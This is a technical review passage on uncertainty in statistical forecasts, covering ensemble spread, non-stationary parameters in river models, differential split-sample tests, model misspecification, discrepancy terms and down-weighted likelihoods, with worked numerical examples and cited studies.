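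In *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, Gallant and Wilson (2026) tested an ensemble of ten neural networks on 269 river catchments in western Canada. The networks differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data, so they were not a posterior sample. At ordinary flows, the standard deviation of the errors was about 2.1 times the spread, corrected for ensemble size. This ratio rose to 5.8 in the highest tenth of observed flows and 17.9 for flows above the training record. The spread still ranked the forecasts very well by likely error. The members contained no measurement error, so the ratio of 2.1 alone is weak evidence that the spread was too small, but the ratio's growth at higher flows is a serious warning.

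Part of that growth comes from sorting by observed flow. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast looks too low on days chosen because the river ran unusually high. When Gallant and Wilson sorted the days by predicted flow, the factor for the highest tenth fell from 5.8 to 4.3. Forecasters should group cases by something known in advance, such as the season or the forecast itself.

### Twenty winters of the North Atlantic Oscillation

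The North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO) is a pressure difference between the Azores and Iceland that affects Europe's winter weather. Siegert, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Framework for Verification and Recalibration of Ensemble Forecasts*, studied forecasts of it by the Met Office, Britain's weather service, for 20 winters with 24 members each. The raw members underestimated how predictable the NAO is, so they had to be recalibrated by fitting a statistical relation between past forecasts and outcomes. The relation's parameters are uncertain because they are estimated from only 20 winters.

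The researchers drew these parameters from a posterior by MCMC and averaged the forecasts over the draws. For comparison, they used an ordinary regression with parameters fixed at their best estimates. Both methods forecast each winter from a fit that left out that winter's outcome.

| Forecast | Average standard deviation | Standard deviation of the forecast means across winters | Average logarithmic score (bits) | Standard error of that average |
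|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, fixed parameters | 6.6 hPa | 5.1 hPa | 5.24 | 0.62 |
| Average over posterior draws | 7.5 hPa | 3.0 hPa | 5.02 | 0.41 |

Including parameter uncertainty made the score worse in most winters, when the NAO was near its average, and better when the NAO was far from its average or from the forecast. Comparing two normal forecasts with the same centre and standard deviations of 6.6 and 7.5 hPa shows why. The wider one scores worse whenever the outcome is within 7.0 hPa of the centre, but never by more than 0.18 bits. It scores better by 1.3 bits when the outcome is 20 hPa away. A few extreme winters can therefore outweigh many winters with slightly worse scores.

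The average gain of 0.22 bits is about half the smaller of the two standard errors. Both methods forecast the same winters, so the standard error of the difference would be a better measure of the uncertainty in this gain, but 20 winters are weak evidence either way.

The methods also differed in ways other than parameter uncertainty. The regression divided its sum of squared residuals by the number of winters, without the usual allowance for two fitted parameters. Correcting this would have widened its forecasts to about 7.0 hPa. The prior favoured a modest correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which lowered the estimate from 0.62 in the data to about 0.42 and pulled the forecast means towards the long-run average.

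In *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration* (2018), Siegert, Sansom and Williams isolated the effect better by comparing the same recalibration formula with and without parameter uncertainty. To include the uncertainty, they refitted the formula to 500 random resamples of the winters and averaged the resulting forecasts. This gave the distributions slightly heavier tails and moved their medians a little towards the long-run average. The logarithmic score improved clearly in 1994, 2005 and 2010, when the outcome fell far into the tail, and was very similar when the outcome fell near the bulk of the forecast. The apparent gain thus depends on three winters, and Siegert and colleagues accept that 20 winters are too few for a robust analysis.

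Their tests on larger data sets are more convincing. For yearly temperatures across the globe, recalibrated from 25 years of data, the coverage of the 90 per cent intervals rose from 81 to 89 per cent when they included parameter uncertainty. But in seasonal forecasts of European temperature from another model, including it made no difference on average.

They also tested 8,879 daily temperature forecasts for a point near New York, refitting the recalibration before each one to a moving window of recent days. The logarithmic score was best with a 400-day window when the parameters were fixed, but with a 50-day window when parameter uncertainty was included. The shorter window meant the recalibration could follow changes in the weather model and the season much more closely.

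## Testing whether the parameters still hold in a later period

A short moving window suits daily temperature forecasts because the next fit can include each day's outcome. No outcomes from 2060 exist yet, so a projection of river flow for that year has to rely on stationarity, the assumption that the training-period fit will still hold.

This assumption has a definite place in the mathematics. Let θ be the right parameter set for the training period and θ′ the right one for the forecast period. The predictive distribution is then

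p(y_new | data) = ∫∫ p(y_new | θ′) p(θ′ | θ) p(θ | data) dθ dθ′

The factor p(θ′ | θ) describes how the parameters may change between the two periods. Assuming stationarity puts all of its probability on θ′ = θ, which reduces the formula to the usual one. A modeller who fits one constant θ makes this assumption before looking at the data. A longer record narrows p(θ | data) but does not change p(θ′ | θ).

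### Three kinds of change

Forecasters use the word non-stationarity for three different problems.

Parameters can fail in a later period when the inputs move outside the range seen in training, even if the system stays the same. The forecast then relies on the equations in conditions where no data have tested them, as when a river model fitted to wet decades has to simulate a long drought. The trend line has this problem in every forecast because its only input is time. Suppose the true trend has always been a slight curve, with an extra term of 0.002 t². During the 30 training years, the curve is never more than 0.27 away from the best straight line, too little to notice among errors with a standard deviation of 1. Ten years after the record ends, the curve is 1.05 above that line.

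**The system itself changes.** A forest burns down, an authority builds a dam, or a new variant of a virus spreads faster than the old one. Efstratiadis, Nalbantis and Koutsoyiannis say that river basins change on every time scale, both in the weather they receive and in their own characteristics. The posterior then describes the system as it was before the change. If the trend's slope rises by 0.1 per year when the record ends, the true line is 1.0 higher after ten years than it would have been, but the members' 90 per cent band extends only 0.90 either side. Even if the fitted line had been exactly right until the change, only about 3 per cent of the members would lie above the new line by then.

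**The statistics of the errors change.** A health authority may cut back on testing, or a river authority may replace a gauge. A drier climate could also change them, since Ammann and colleagues found that a river model's errors last longer in dry weather. The centre of the forecast can stay right while the band around it has the wrong width. In the trend example, suppose the errors' standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.5.

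The table shows how often the full 90 per cent predictive band, with random errors included, would contain a new reading.

| What differs from the fitted model | 10 years ahead | 30 years ahead | Where most misses fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% | both sides |
| Line slightly curved all along | 76% | 13% | above |
| Slope rises by 0.1 when the record ends | 77% | 30% | above |
| Errors 1.5 times as large | 76% | 80% | both sides |

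After ten years the three faults have almost the same effect on coverage, although they need different remedies. The ensemble spread is the same in every row because the ensemble comes from the same posterior each time.

With correlated errors, the members' standard deviation at ten years would be 1.07, and about 17 per cent of them would lie above the steeper line. The extra spread helps only by accident, because it comes from uncertainty about the old slope and would be the same if the slope had never changed.

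### The differential split-sample test

Nobody can test stationarity against the future, but a modeller can test it against past changes. Hydrologists have long fitted a model to one part of a record and checked it on the rest. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, argued that the check should resemble the model's intended use as closely as possible. For a model that has to work in a different climate, he proposed the differential split-sample test, which deliberately makes the two parts of the record differ in climate. With a posterior ensemble, it goes like this:

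1. Choose a wet block and a dry block of years from the record.
2. Fit the model to the wet block and draw an ensemble from the posterior.
3. Run the members through the dry block with the observed weather, add random errors, and check the bias and coverage against the observed flows.
4. Swap the blocks and repeat.
5. Do the same with two blocks of similar climate, to see how much accuracy the model loses from any change of period.

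Klemeš called passing the test a necessary but not sufficient condition for an adequate model. The future may be drier than the driest block, or it may differ in some way that the blocks did not differ from each other, such as temperature.

The test also requires the modeller to guess beforehand which climate variable matters, and a typical record has only two or three strongly contrasting blocks. Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, avoided both limits by fitting each model to every ten-year window in a record, moving the window forward one year at a time, and running each fit on all the windows that did not overlap with it. They did this with three river models, which had four, six and seven parameters, on 216 catchments in south-east Australia, most with records from 1974 to 2006. Many catchments had 156 such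 tests.

For each test, they divided the error of the transferred parameters by the error of parameters fitted to the test window. This removes the error the model would make anyway and leaves the error that comes from using parameters from another period. The table gives the typical increase in error.

| River model | Increase in error, similar rainfall in both windows | Increase in error, training window 15% wetter |
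|---|---|---|
| GR4J (4 parameters) | 18% | 30% |
| MORDOR6 (6 parameters) | 18% | 40% |
| SIMHYD (7 parameters) | 20% | 30% |

Much of the loss therefore occurs even when average rainfall stays the same. Coron and colleagues attribute it to the models' approximations and to differences that average rainfall doesn't capture, such as how the rain is spread over the days. The additional loss grew with the difference in rainfall and was larger when the models moved from wet years to dry ones than from dry to wet. Changes in temperature had no comparable effect, probably because water limits runoff in that region more than energy does.

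The models also consistently misjudged total runoff. Parameters from wetter years gave too much runoff in drier years, and parameters from drier years gave too little in wetter ones. When rainfall differed by 10 to 20 per cent and potential evaporation by 1 to 2 per cent, the bias averaged about 20 per cent. A small error in the water balance can cause a bias this large because only 15 per cent of the rain becomes runoff in the typical catchment, so a model that misjudges what happens to 3 per cent of the rain gets the runoff wrong by a fifth.

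Rivers differed widely around these averages, so a result from one river is a poor guide to another. On the Rose River, parameters from wet and dry decades gave similar simulations of 1978–1987. On Pranjip Creek, the simulated flows varied very widely, and their order almost exactly matched how wet or dry each training window had been. Coron and colleagues could not explain this contrast from the catchments' characteristics, though the worst cases tended to be catchments where little of the rain becomes runoff.

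Other regions show the same asymmetry. Jahanshahi, Booij and Patil (2025), in *Dependence of rainfall-runoff model performance on calibration conditions under changing climatic conditions*, found that the parameters of the river model HBV transferred better from drier to wetter conditions in 576 Iranian catchments. Fowler, Peel and colleagues, in *Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions*, cite two earlier attempts to estimate how much rainfall can change before parameters stop performing acceptably. In 61 Australian catchments, Vaze and colleagues found that parameters usually remained acceptable if rainfall fell by no more than 15 per cent or rose by no more than 20 per cent. For five American catchments, the limits were a 10 per cent fall and a 20 per cent rise.

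### Posterior draws compared with refitted parameters

Coron and colleagues used one best parameter set per window, but a forecaster with a posterior ensemble needs to know whether its spread already covers the differences between periods. Brigode, Oudin and Perrin (2013), in *Hydrological model parameter instability*, tested this on 89 catchments in northern and central France, with two river models. For each catchment they identified four best-fitting parameter sets, using periods with contrasting climates, and 2,000 posterior parameter sets. They then compared the flows simulated with all these sets for the observed past and for a future climate.

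The projections from the posterior sets stayed close to the projection from the single best set. With both models, the choice of training period was the major source of variability in future flows. A forecast range based only on the 2,000 posterior sets would therefore have left out the larger source of uncertainty.

Brigode and colleagues limit this conclusion to the evaluation approach they followed, and the limit matters. The width of a posterior depends heavily on the error model, so a likelihood that made more allowance for persistent errors would have narrowed the gap. It would be wrong, though, to treat the result as a mere accident of a sharp likelihood. If the equations and the error model were both right, the best fits from separate periods would scatter about as much as their posteriors imply. For a parameter with estimates b₁ and b₂ from two periods, and posterior standard deviations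 s₁ and s₂, the ratio

z = (b₁ − b₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

should usually lie between −2 and 2. If it is often larger, something in the model or the error model is wrong, and the posterior is too narrow for forecasting whatever the cause.

In a 2011 study, Merz, Parajka and Blöschl fitted HBV separately to six consecutive five-year periods, from 1976 to 2006, in 273 Austrian catchments. The snow and soil moisture parameters showed clear trends, and one that controls how much runoff the rain generates doubled on average. When they used parameters from the first period to simulate the last, median flows were off by 15 per cent on average and high flows by about 35 per cent. Coron and colleagues note that the parameter trends were about as large as the differences between regions with different climates.

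Merz and colleagues concluded that the trends came from real changes in the catchments, which had become warmer and drier, and not from the fitting. But a fitted parameter can also change when the catchment stays the same.

### Why a fitted parameter drifts

Suppose a basin loses 600 millimetres of rain a year to evaporation and the rest runs off. A modeller leaves evaporation out and assumes runoff is a fixed share c of the rain. In a wet decade with 1,000 millimetres of rain a year, the runoff is 400 millimetres and the fitted c is 0.40. In a dry decade with 800 millimetres, the runoff is 200 millimetres and the fitted c is 0.25. The fitted c falls by more than a third, although the basin works as before.

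The value of c drifts because the parameter describes the share of rain that runs off and also compensates for the missing evaporation, which takes a larger share of the rain in dry years. The compensation is right only for the climate it was fitted to. With the wet-decade value, the model simulates 320 millimetres in the dry decade, 60 per cent too much. With the dry-decade value, it simulates 250 millimetres in the wet decade, 38 per cent too little. Part of the asymmetry between wet-to-dry and dry-to-wet transfers may come from dividing the error by a smaller flow in the dry period.

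The wet-decade posterior is too narrow to cover the model's error in the dry decade. If rainfall varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 100 millimetres, the wet decade's residuals have a standard deviation of about 60 millimetres, and c has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.02. In the dry decade, 95 per cent of the members then simulate between 290 and 350 millimetres, compared with the true 200. Refitting to the dry decade does reveal the fault, because the z ratio for the difference between the two decades' values of c is about 4.

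Real river models include evaporation, but they have simplifications of the same kind. Coron and colleagues mainly suspect errors in the water budget. Models crudely represent groundwater flow between neighbouring basins. If rain gauges record too little rain, the fit compensates by adjusting another parameter, and the size of that adjustment is wrong once rainfall changes. The dominant processes may also differ between wet and dry regimes, in which case fitting to wet years provides no information about dry ones.

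The wet decade alone contains a clue that c = 0.40 may not hold in a later period. In a year with 1,100 millimetres of rain, the model simulates 440 millimetres of runoff against a true 500. In a year with 900 millimetres, it simulates 360 against a true 300. The model gives too little runoff in wet years and too much in dry ones, so its yearly bias is correlated with rainfall.

In *Lack of robustness of hydrological models*, Santos, Andréassian and colleagues (2024) applied the robustness assessment test to three models of very different complexity in 352 catchments in Denmark, France and Sweden. The test checks whether a model's yearly bias is correlated with that year's temperature, rainfall or humidity index (the ratio of rainfall to potential evaporation). It needs only one simulated record, at least 20 years long. All three models had similar problems overall, but not necessarily in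 the same catchments.

The test takes little compute, so it suits models that are too slow to refit many times. Modellers can also apply it to a posterior ensemble by running it on the ensemble's mean. At the 5 per cent significance level that Santos and colleagues used, about 18 of the 352 catchments would fail for each climate variable by chance alone. A failure also does not reveal its cause, because a drifting gauge can produce the same correlation as a missing process.

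### Good parameter sets that the fit passes over

A model can fail a split-sample test simply because calibration missed a parameter set that works in both periods. Calibration to wet years picks the set that fits those years best, but another set that fits them almost as well may also work in dry years. Fowler and colleagues tested this with five river models on 86 Australian catchments, 430 combinations in all. For each combination, they searched for parameter sets that offered the best available trade-offs between performance in a dry period and in the rest of the record, then checked whether any of these sets performed acceptably in both.

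| Standard for an acceptable fit | Failures in the split-sample test | Failures where a good set existed | Failures where none was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 282 | 155 | 127 |
| Higher | 347 | 120 | 227 |

More than half of the failures under the lower standard were not due to the model's equations, so the equations may be better than the test results imply. But a posterior ensemble would probably leave out the parameter set that performs well in both periods if the daily record is long and the likelihood assumes independent errors. A likelihood that allows for correlated errors is more likely to keep that set.

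The search used the dry years as well as the others, so it shows that robust sets exist but not that a forecaster could have found them beforehand. Fowler and colleagues say they are not proposing it as a way to fit models. They also describe a case in which no such set turned up, where Choi and Beven tested many parameter sets for a South Korean river and sorted the record into 15 types of conditions. The sets did well by ordinary measures on the whole record, but none was acceptable in all 15.

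### Changes too small to detect

Parameters fitted to different periods always differ somewhat, and the difference may be only sampling error. If a modeller splits the 30-year trend record in half, the slope fitted to each half has a standard deviation of 0.060 per year, so the difference between the two slopes has a standard deviation of 0.085 even if the true slope never changed. A real change of 0.1, which would ruin the forecast, would be only about 1.2 standard deviations.

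It takes many years of new data to tell whether the parameters still hold. Suppose the slope rises by 0.1 when the record ends, and the forecaster knows the exact year of the change. If the errors are independent, the estimated change takes about 16 more years to reach twice its standard deviation, and by then the true line is 1.6 above the old forecast. If the errors are correlated, it takes longer.

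In *Identifying stochastic model parameter non-stationarity over multi-centennial timescales*, a study of drought risk in Australia, Armstrong, Kiem and colleagues argue that instrumental records are so short and so correlated from year to year that the posteriors for any two periods are wide and overlap whether or not the climate has changed. They therefore used an ice core from Law Dome in Antarctica, which provides a record of about 2,000 years of summer sea salt, a quantity linked to rainfall in eastern Australia. They fitted two statistical models of year-to-year variation to different periods, each centuries long, and compared the posteriors.

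The mean and standard deviation had changed between periods, but the persistence from one year to the next had not. The change in standard deviation is an example of error statistics shifting without human influence. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models fitted to less than about a century of measurements are poorly suited to estimating long-term drought risk. The evidence is indirect, because the link between sea salt and rainfall may have varied over the 2,000 years. It still undermines the common practice of treating a non-significant difference between two short periods as proof of stationarity.

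### Responses and their costs

Once the tests are done, the forecaster can refit the model to the whole record. Arsenault, Brissette and Martel (2018) found that this gave more robust parameters than holding some years back, and that robustness improved with the length of the training period. But a fit to the whole record averages over its wet and dry years, and may not hold in a climate outside their range.

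#### Fitting on similar years

Vaze and colleagues, among others, recommend fitting to the part of the record that most resembles the expected future, such as the driest years for a drier climate. In the evaporation example, suppose the driest decade on record had 900 millimetres of rain. The fitted c would be 0.33, and the simulated runoff for a future with 800 millimetres of rain would be 267 millimetres. That is a third too high, compared with 60 per cent for the wet-decade fit.

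The method's main limit is that it works only for climates already in the record, as the remaining error shows and Fowler and colleagues also point out. The method also discards data. If the errors are independent, fitting on a third of the years makes the parameters' standard deviations about 1.7 times as large.

#### Pooling draws from several periods

The modeller can instead fit the model separately to several periods, draw members from each posterior and pool them. By the law of total variance, the pooled variance is the average variance within the periods plus the variance of the period means. The ensemble then includes the differences between periods that Brigode and colleagues measured.

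Pooling draws from different periods also widens the ensemble when nothing has changed. For the trend with a constant slope, pooling draws from the two halves of the record gives the slope a standard deviation of about 0.073 per year, more than three times the 0.021 from the full record. For a river with decades of daily data, the increase in spread is much smaller, because even a short period constrains the parameters well.

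Pooling treats every period as equally relevant, which can waste information. In the Pranjip Creek simulations, the members fitted to wet decades gave the highest flows and those fitted to dry decades gave the lowest, so a forecaster who expects a drier future has good reason to give the dry-decade members more weight.

#### Adding the transfer error

A simpler option is to measure the transfer error in split-sample tests and add it to the forecast spread. If total runoff was typically wrong by 20 per cent in tests where rainfall changed by the expected amount, the forecaster can multiply each member by its own random factor with a standard deviation of 0.2. The factor must stay constant throughout the run because the bias lasts as long as the new climate does. If parameter uncertainty alone gave a spread of 5 per cent, it would account for about 6 per cent of the combined variance.

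This gives the ensemble a realistic spread but does not shift its centre. If the tests show that the model consistently predicts too much runoff in dry years, for example, the factor's average should be below 1 to correct for it.

#### Borrowing from other places

Hughes and Kim (2025), in *Development and evaluation of "climate-robust" rainfall runoff model parameter libraries*, use data from other locations to cover climates missing from a river's own record, on the premise that its future climate may already exist elsewhere. They ran candidate parameter sets for two river models, GR4J and the more complex Sacramento model, on all 207 of their Australian catchments, and built a library from the sets that adequately reproduced the observed share of rain that becomes runoff. To model a particular river, they chose the sets from the library that best matched its flow record.

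In the evaporation example, no single value of c could pass this selection, because c would have to be 0.40 in a wet basin and 0.25 in a dry one. The modeller would learn that the equation was wrong before using it in a forecast.

The library fitted the historical record somewhat less well than ordinary optimisation for each catchment, but its simulations behaved more realistically when Hughes and Kim changed the climate inputs. The ordinary parameters were often tolerable if rainfall fell by no more than 25 per cent, but with larger falls there was a high risk that they would overestimate or underestimate the share of runoff. This limit is looser than the 15 per cent of Vaze and colleagues, but the two are not directly comparable because Hughes and Kim's concerns the share of runoff and Vaze's concerns the overall fit.

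The weak point is the assumption that differences between places can stand in for changes over time. A basin that has been dry for thousands of years has vegetation and soils adapted to drought, while a wet basin that dries out within 30 years still has its old forest. The library is probably most trustworthy for slow changes and for choosing between parameter sets that fit the local record about equally well.

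#### Letting the parameters drift

All the methods so far keep the parameters constant within each run. The alternative is to give p(θ′ | θ) an explicit form and estimate it. The most common choice is a random walk, in which each year's parameters equal the previous year's plus a small random change. In 2005, Cogley, Morozov and Sargent applied this to British inflation, letting both the coefficients and the size of the random shocks drift over time. Their model therefore allows for changes in both the system and the error statistics. They compared its forecast distributions with the Bank of England's published ones.

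In the trend example, suppose the slope changes each year by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. The modeller fits a model with this drift to the same 30 readings, and each member's slope keeps drifting through the forecast period.

| Years after the record | Standard deviation of the line, constant slope | Standard deviation of the line, drifting slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
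| 30 | 0.96 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.42 | 7.0 |

The drift widens the forecast in two ways. Old readings give less information about the current slope, so the slope's standard deviation at the end of the record is 0.038 instead of 0.021. Future changes in the slope also accumulate, and over long periods their contribution to the variance grows with the cube of the lead time.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumed drift size of 0.01, which the record can hardly determine. A drift of this size would typically change the slope by about 0.04 between the middles of the two halves of the record. Even without drift, the difference between the slopes estimated from the two halves would have a standard deviation twice that large. The prior for the drift size therefore largely determines the width of the 100-year forecast, so the forecaster should report results for several drift sizes.

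Letting parameters drift can also hide a fault in the equations. In the evaporation example, a drifting c would fall from 0.40 to 0.25 as rainfall declined and fit both decades well, but nothing in a random walk would make it keep falling in a still drier future. Some hydrologists make the parameters depend on climate, which would handle this case as long as the relationship holds. Santos and colleagues call such methods a "patch" because the methods do not explain why the parameters depend on climate.

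#### Allowing for sudden breaks

A random walk suits gradual changes in parameters but is poorly suited to sudden ones, such as those caused by a new dam or a change of policy. In a 2006 paper, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann modelled sudden changes as breaks. The parameters stay constant between breaks, and each new regime has parameters drawn from a common distribution, which the modeller estimates from past regimes. In each simulated future, a break may occur at random, and the run then continues with newly drawn parameters. The method forecast US Treasury bill rates better than a range of alternatives.

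Estimating how often the parameters change, and by how much, requires a record with enough breaks. If a 30-year record contains one break, the simplest estimate of the break rate is 1 in 30 a year, which gives a 29 per cent chance of another within ten years. But with a flat prior on the yearly probability of a break, the 90 per cent posterior range is about 1 to 15 per cent, which corresponds to a chance of 11 to 80 per cent over ten years. The sizes of future breaks are even less certain, because the record contains only one example.

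## What to do when no parameter set is right

Choi and Beven tested many parameter sets on a South Korean river and found none that was acceptable in all 15 types of conditions. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that no parameter set makes both the model and its error model true. Nearly every forecasting model is misspecified to some degree, because all of them simplify. The effects on a posterior ensemble get worse as the record gets longer.

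### How the posterior settles on the least wrong parameter set

Assuming independent errors, a parameter set that fitted the Leaf River record 1 per cent worse than the best set had about one nine-thousandth of the best set's posterior density. This holds even if the best set is wrong, as long as it is less wrong than the others.

With a long record, the posterior is approximately normal and narrows as 1/√n, as it would if the model were right. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that the posterior centres on the parameter set whose predictions are closest to the true distribution of the data, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average amount by which the log density under the truth exceeds the log density under the model. For normal errors of a fixed size, the closest set is the one with the smallest mean squared residual.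 As the record grows, the parametric spread shrinks to zero, but the gap between that set's predictions and reality remains.

*Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) illustrates this with an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work y. Without friction, each unit of effort would yield 0.65 units of work. Friction takes a larger share as effort increases, so the real output is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). A modeller who ignores friction fits the straight line y = βx. The table shows the posterior mean and standard deviation of β for observations over different ranges of effort, as given in *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015).

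| Range of effort in training | 11 observations | 31 observations | 91 observations | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 (0) |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 (0) |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.529 (0.011) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle row, the true value of 0.65 is 3.0 standard deviations from the posterior mean with 11 observations and 6.6 with 91. With unlimited data, the posterior would concentrate entirely at the wrong value, 0.565. *Estimating systematic errors in Bayesian inversion using transport maps* (2025) repeats the experiment with a different method and also finds that more measurements cannot compensate for the wrong model.

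The fault is hard to see in the residuals. For efforts from 0.1 to 4, the best line is never more than about 0.1 from the real curve, while the observation errors are roughly 0.25, judging by the posterior widths. But at an effort of 6, the line fitted to 91 observations forecasts 3.43, with a 95 per cent band from 3.28 to 3.57, and the real output is 3.0. The true slope of 0.65 would do even worse, forecasting 3.9, so in a wrong model the physically correct parameter value is not necessarily the best one for forecasting.

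O'Hagan's second example is closer to an ordinary forecast. An object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. The model assumes exponential cooling, which is not quite right. Each row comes from 91 observations.

| Training times | Initial heating rate (true 10) | Time of peak (true 2.24) | Peak temperature (true 12.17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10.57 (0.11) | 5.00 (0.47) | 19.42 (1.55) |
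| 0.2 to 2 | 11.11 (0.13) | 3.61 (0.13) | 14.75 (0.38) |
| 0.4 to 4 | 12.77 (0.19) | 2.52 (0.04) | 11.85 (0.08) |

The ensemble trained on the earliest times forecasts a peak that is far too hot and more than twice as late as the real one. Its spread is wide, but the true peak temperature is still 4.7 standard deviations away. Training past the peak improves the forecast but makes the estimated heating rate less accurate, because that parameter increasingly compensates for the wrong cooling curve.

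Adding residual draws to each member, as described earlier, would make the bands about the right width on average over the training range, but it would not move the centre of the forecast. The main remedies change the error model, the weight given to the data, the goal of the fit, or how members are selected.

### Adding a discrepancy term

The oldest of these repairs dates from 2001, when Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, gave the difference between model and reality its own term:

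observation = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + random error

Here f is the model, x is the input and δ is the discrepancy, an unknown function that the modeller estimates together with θ. The usual prior for δ is a Gaussian process with mean zero, which makes δ similar at neighbouring inputs and lets it differ freely at distant ones. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends including δ when the residuals after fitting form a smooth or correlated pattern.

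If x is time and the correlation decays exponentially, δ at evenly spaced times is an AR(1) series. Ruckert and colleagues combined an AR(1) series with measurement errors in their sea-level fits, so those fits used a discrepancy model of this kind.

For the machine, the discrepancy term makes the posterior of the slope much wider. The posterior no longer narrows around the wrong value as data accumulate, but it still misses the true value of 0.65. Forecasts inside the training range, such as at an effort of 1.5, are right and improve with more data. At an effort of 6, which is outside that range, more data between 0 and 4 do not help.

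O'Hagan attributes both results to a lack of identifiability. For any slope, some discrepancy makes the sum match reality exactly, so even perfect data fit all these combinations equally well. The table shows this for three slopes. Its last column assumes the discrepancy has returned to its prior mean of zero far from the data.

| Slope β | Model at effort 4 | Discrepancy needed there (real output 2.17) | Forecast at effort 20 (real output 6.5) |
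|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | +0.17 | 10.0 |
| 0.57 | 2.28 | −0.11 | 11.4 |
| 0.65 | 2.60 | −0.43 | 13.0 |

All three fit the training range equally well, and all three forecasts are far too high.

Prior knowledge about the discrepancy can distinguish between parameter values that fit the data equally well. O'Hagan's version required δ to have zero value and zero slope at zero effort, and to be decreasing at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5, as friction would make it. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan report recovering the true slope only with realistic priors like these. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) objects that such quantitative conditions on the discrepancy's derivatives are hard to obtain. Its own method recovers exactly 0.65 only when the modeller supplies the total work lost to friction over the training range, and a modeller who knew that could probably have included friction in the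 model.

Forecasting in time is a further difficulty because the forecast period is always outside the training period. A discrepancy that depends on the date fades to zero there, leaving the uncorrected model's forecast with a wider band. The discrepancy can carry over if it depends instead on conditions that recur, such as rainfall.

Yuchi, Grosskopf and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables*, take this approach for the binding energies of atomic nuclei. Their correction depends on quantities that the simulation computes along the way, and they penalise large corrections so that the correction does not absorb what the physical model should explain. Their method predicted better than the baselines. For a river, the correction could depend on the simulated soil moisture, but it would still be unreliable in a drought that made the simulated soil drier than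 any in the training data.

#### Keeping each correction with its parameter set

Once the fit includes a discrepancy, each ensemble member consists of a parameter set and its own discrepancy. If the slope is too high, the discrepancy is negative, so the two errors partly cancel. If a forecaster saves only the parameter sets and later adds independently drawn discrepancies, the errors no longer cancel in this way.

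In *Neglecting correlations leads to misestimated model errors in EFT predictions*, Carter, Furnstahl and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring the correlation between parametric uncertainty and model discrepancy. They used a test problem for nuclear physics, where many theories are series cut off after a few terms. They fitted a cubic polynomial to ten points from a known curve, with errors of 5 per cent, and treated the missing fourth-order term as the discrepancy. At one input, the standard deviation from the parameters alone was 1.6 times the correct total, and that from the discrepancy alone was 1.2 times the correct total. Adding the variances as if the two were independent gives √(1.6² + 1.2²), or 2.0 times the correct standard deviation. With data errors of 1 per cent, the factor was eight.

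Unlike most faults in a misspecified fit, this one makes a forecast too uncertain. The remedy is to sample parameters and discrepancy jointly and keep each pair together, for the same reason that the trend's intercept and slope had to stay paired. Variations in parameters and discrepancy cancel strongly only when the forecast quantity is closely related to the training data, so the cancellation helps little far outside the training range.

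### Giving the data less weight

A simpler repair raises the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ)^w p(θ)

The n observations then count as wn, and in a long record the posterior's standard deviations grow by a factor of 1/√w. With w = 0.25, the trend slope's standard deviation rises from 0.021 to 0.042. The centre barely moves unless the prior is strong. Each ensemble member is still a candidate for the single best parameter set, but the modeller accepts a wider range of candidates.

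Several methods described earlier do this under other names. The correction for correlated errors used w = (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). GLUE's usual score on the Leaf River is equivalent to w = 1/913, and Wong's factor for pairs of climate and sea-level parameters is even smaller, at 0.000128.

The machine's 91 observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4 gave a slope of 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012. Bringing the true slope within two standard deviations would require a w of about 0.09, which makes the 91 observations count as about eight. The forecast at an effort of 6 would then run from about 2.95 to 3.90, which just includes the real output of 3.0. At an effort of 20, the forecast would be 11.4 ± 1.6, still far above the real output of 6.5.

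In that calculation I used the true slope to choose w, which no forecaster could do. The methods that Jewson reviews rely on the data, but they have different aims:

- Syring and Martin choose w so that the posterior's intervals have the right coverage over repeated samples.
- Lyddon and colleagues match the posterior to the scatter of estimates from a Bayesian bootstrap, which refits the model with random weights on the observations.
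- The "safe Bayes" approach of Grünwald and colleagues tunes w for predictive performance, so that w falls when the model fits badly.

In the first method, coverage refers to the least wrong parameter value, which is 0.565 for the machine. A modeller can get that coverage exactly right and still be wrong about the slope and the forecast.

A single w also cannot suit every parameter. Suppose daily errors have a day-to-day correlation of 0.8. A parameter that raises the flow every day needs a w of about 1/9, because its estimate depends on the average error. A parameter that raises the flow one day and lowers it the next needs a w of about 9, because its estimate depends on differences between neighbouring days, in which the errors mostly cancel. A common w of 1/9 would make the second parameter's standard deviation nine times too large. Jewson describes alternatives that adjust the whole shape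 of the posterior, but these still centre it on the same parameter set.

A more fundamental objection is that a fixed w only delays the collapse. With w = 0.09, a thousand observations narrow the posterior as much as 90 would at full weight. White, Bandy and Portone (2025) make this point about down-weighted posteriors in general in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*. If w falls in proportion to 1/n, as it effectively does in GLUE, the ensemble keeps its width however long the record, but that width is set by the modeller's choice rather than the data.

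### Rewarding the mixture instead of the members

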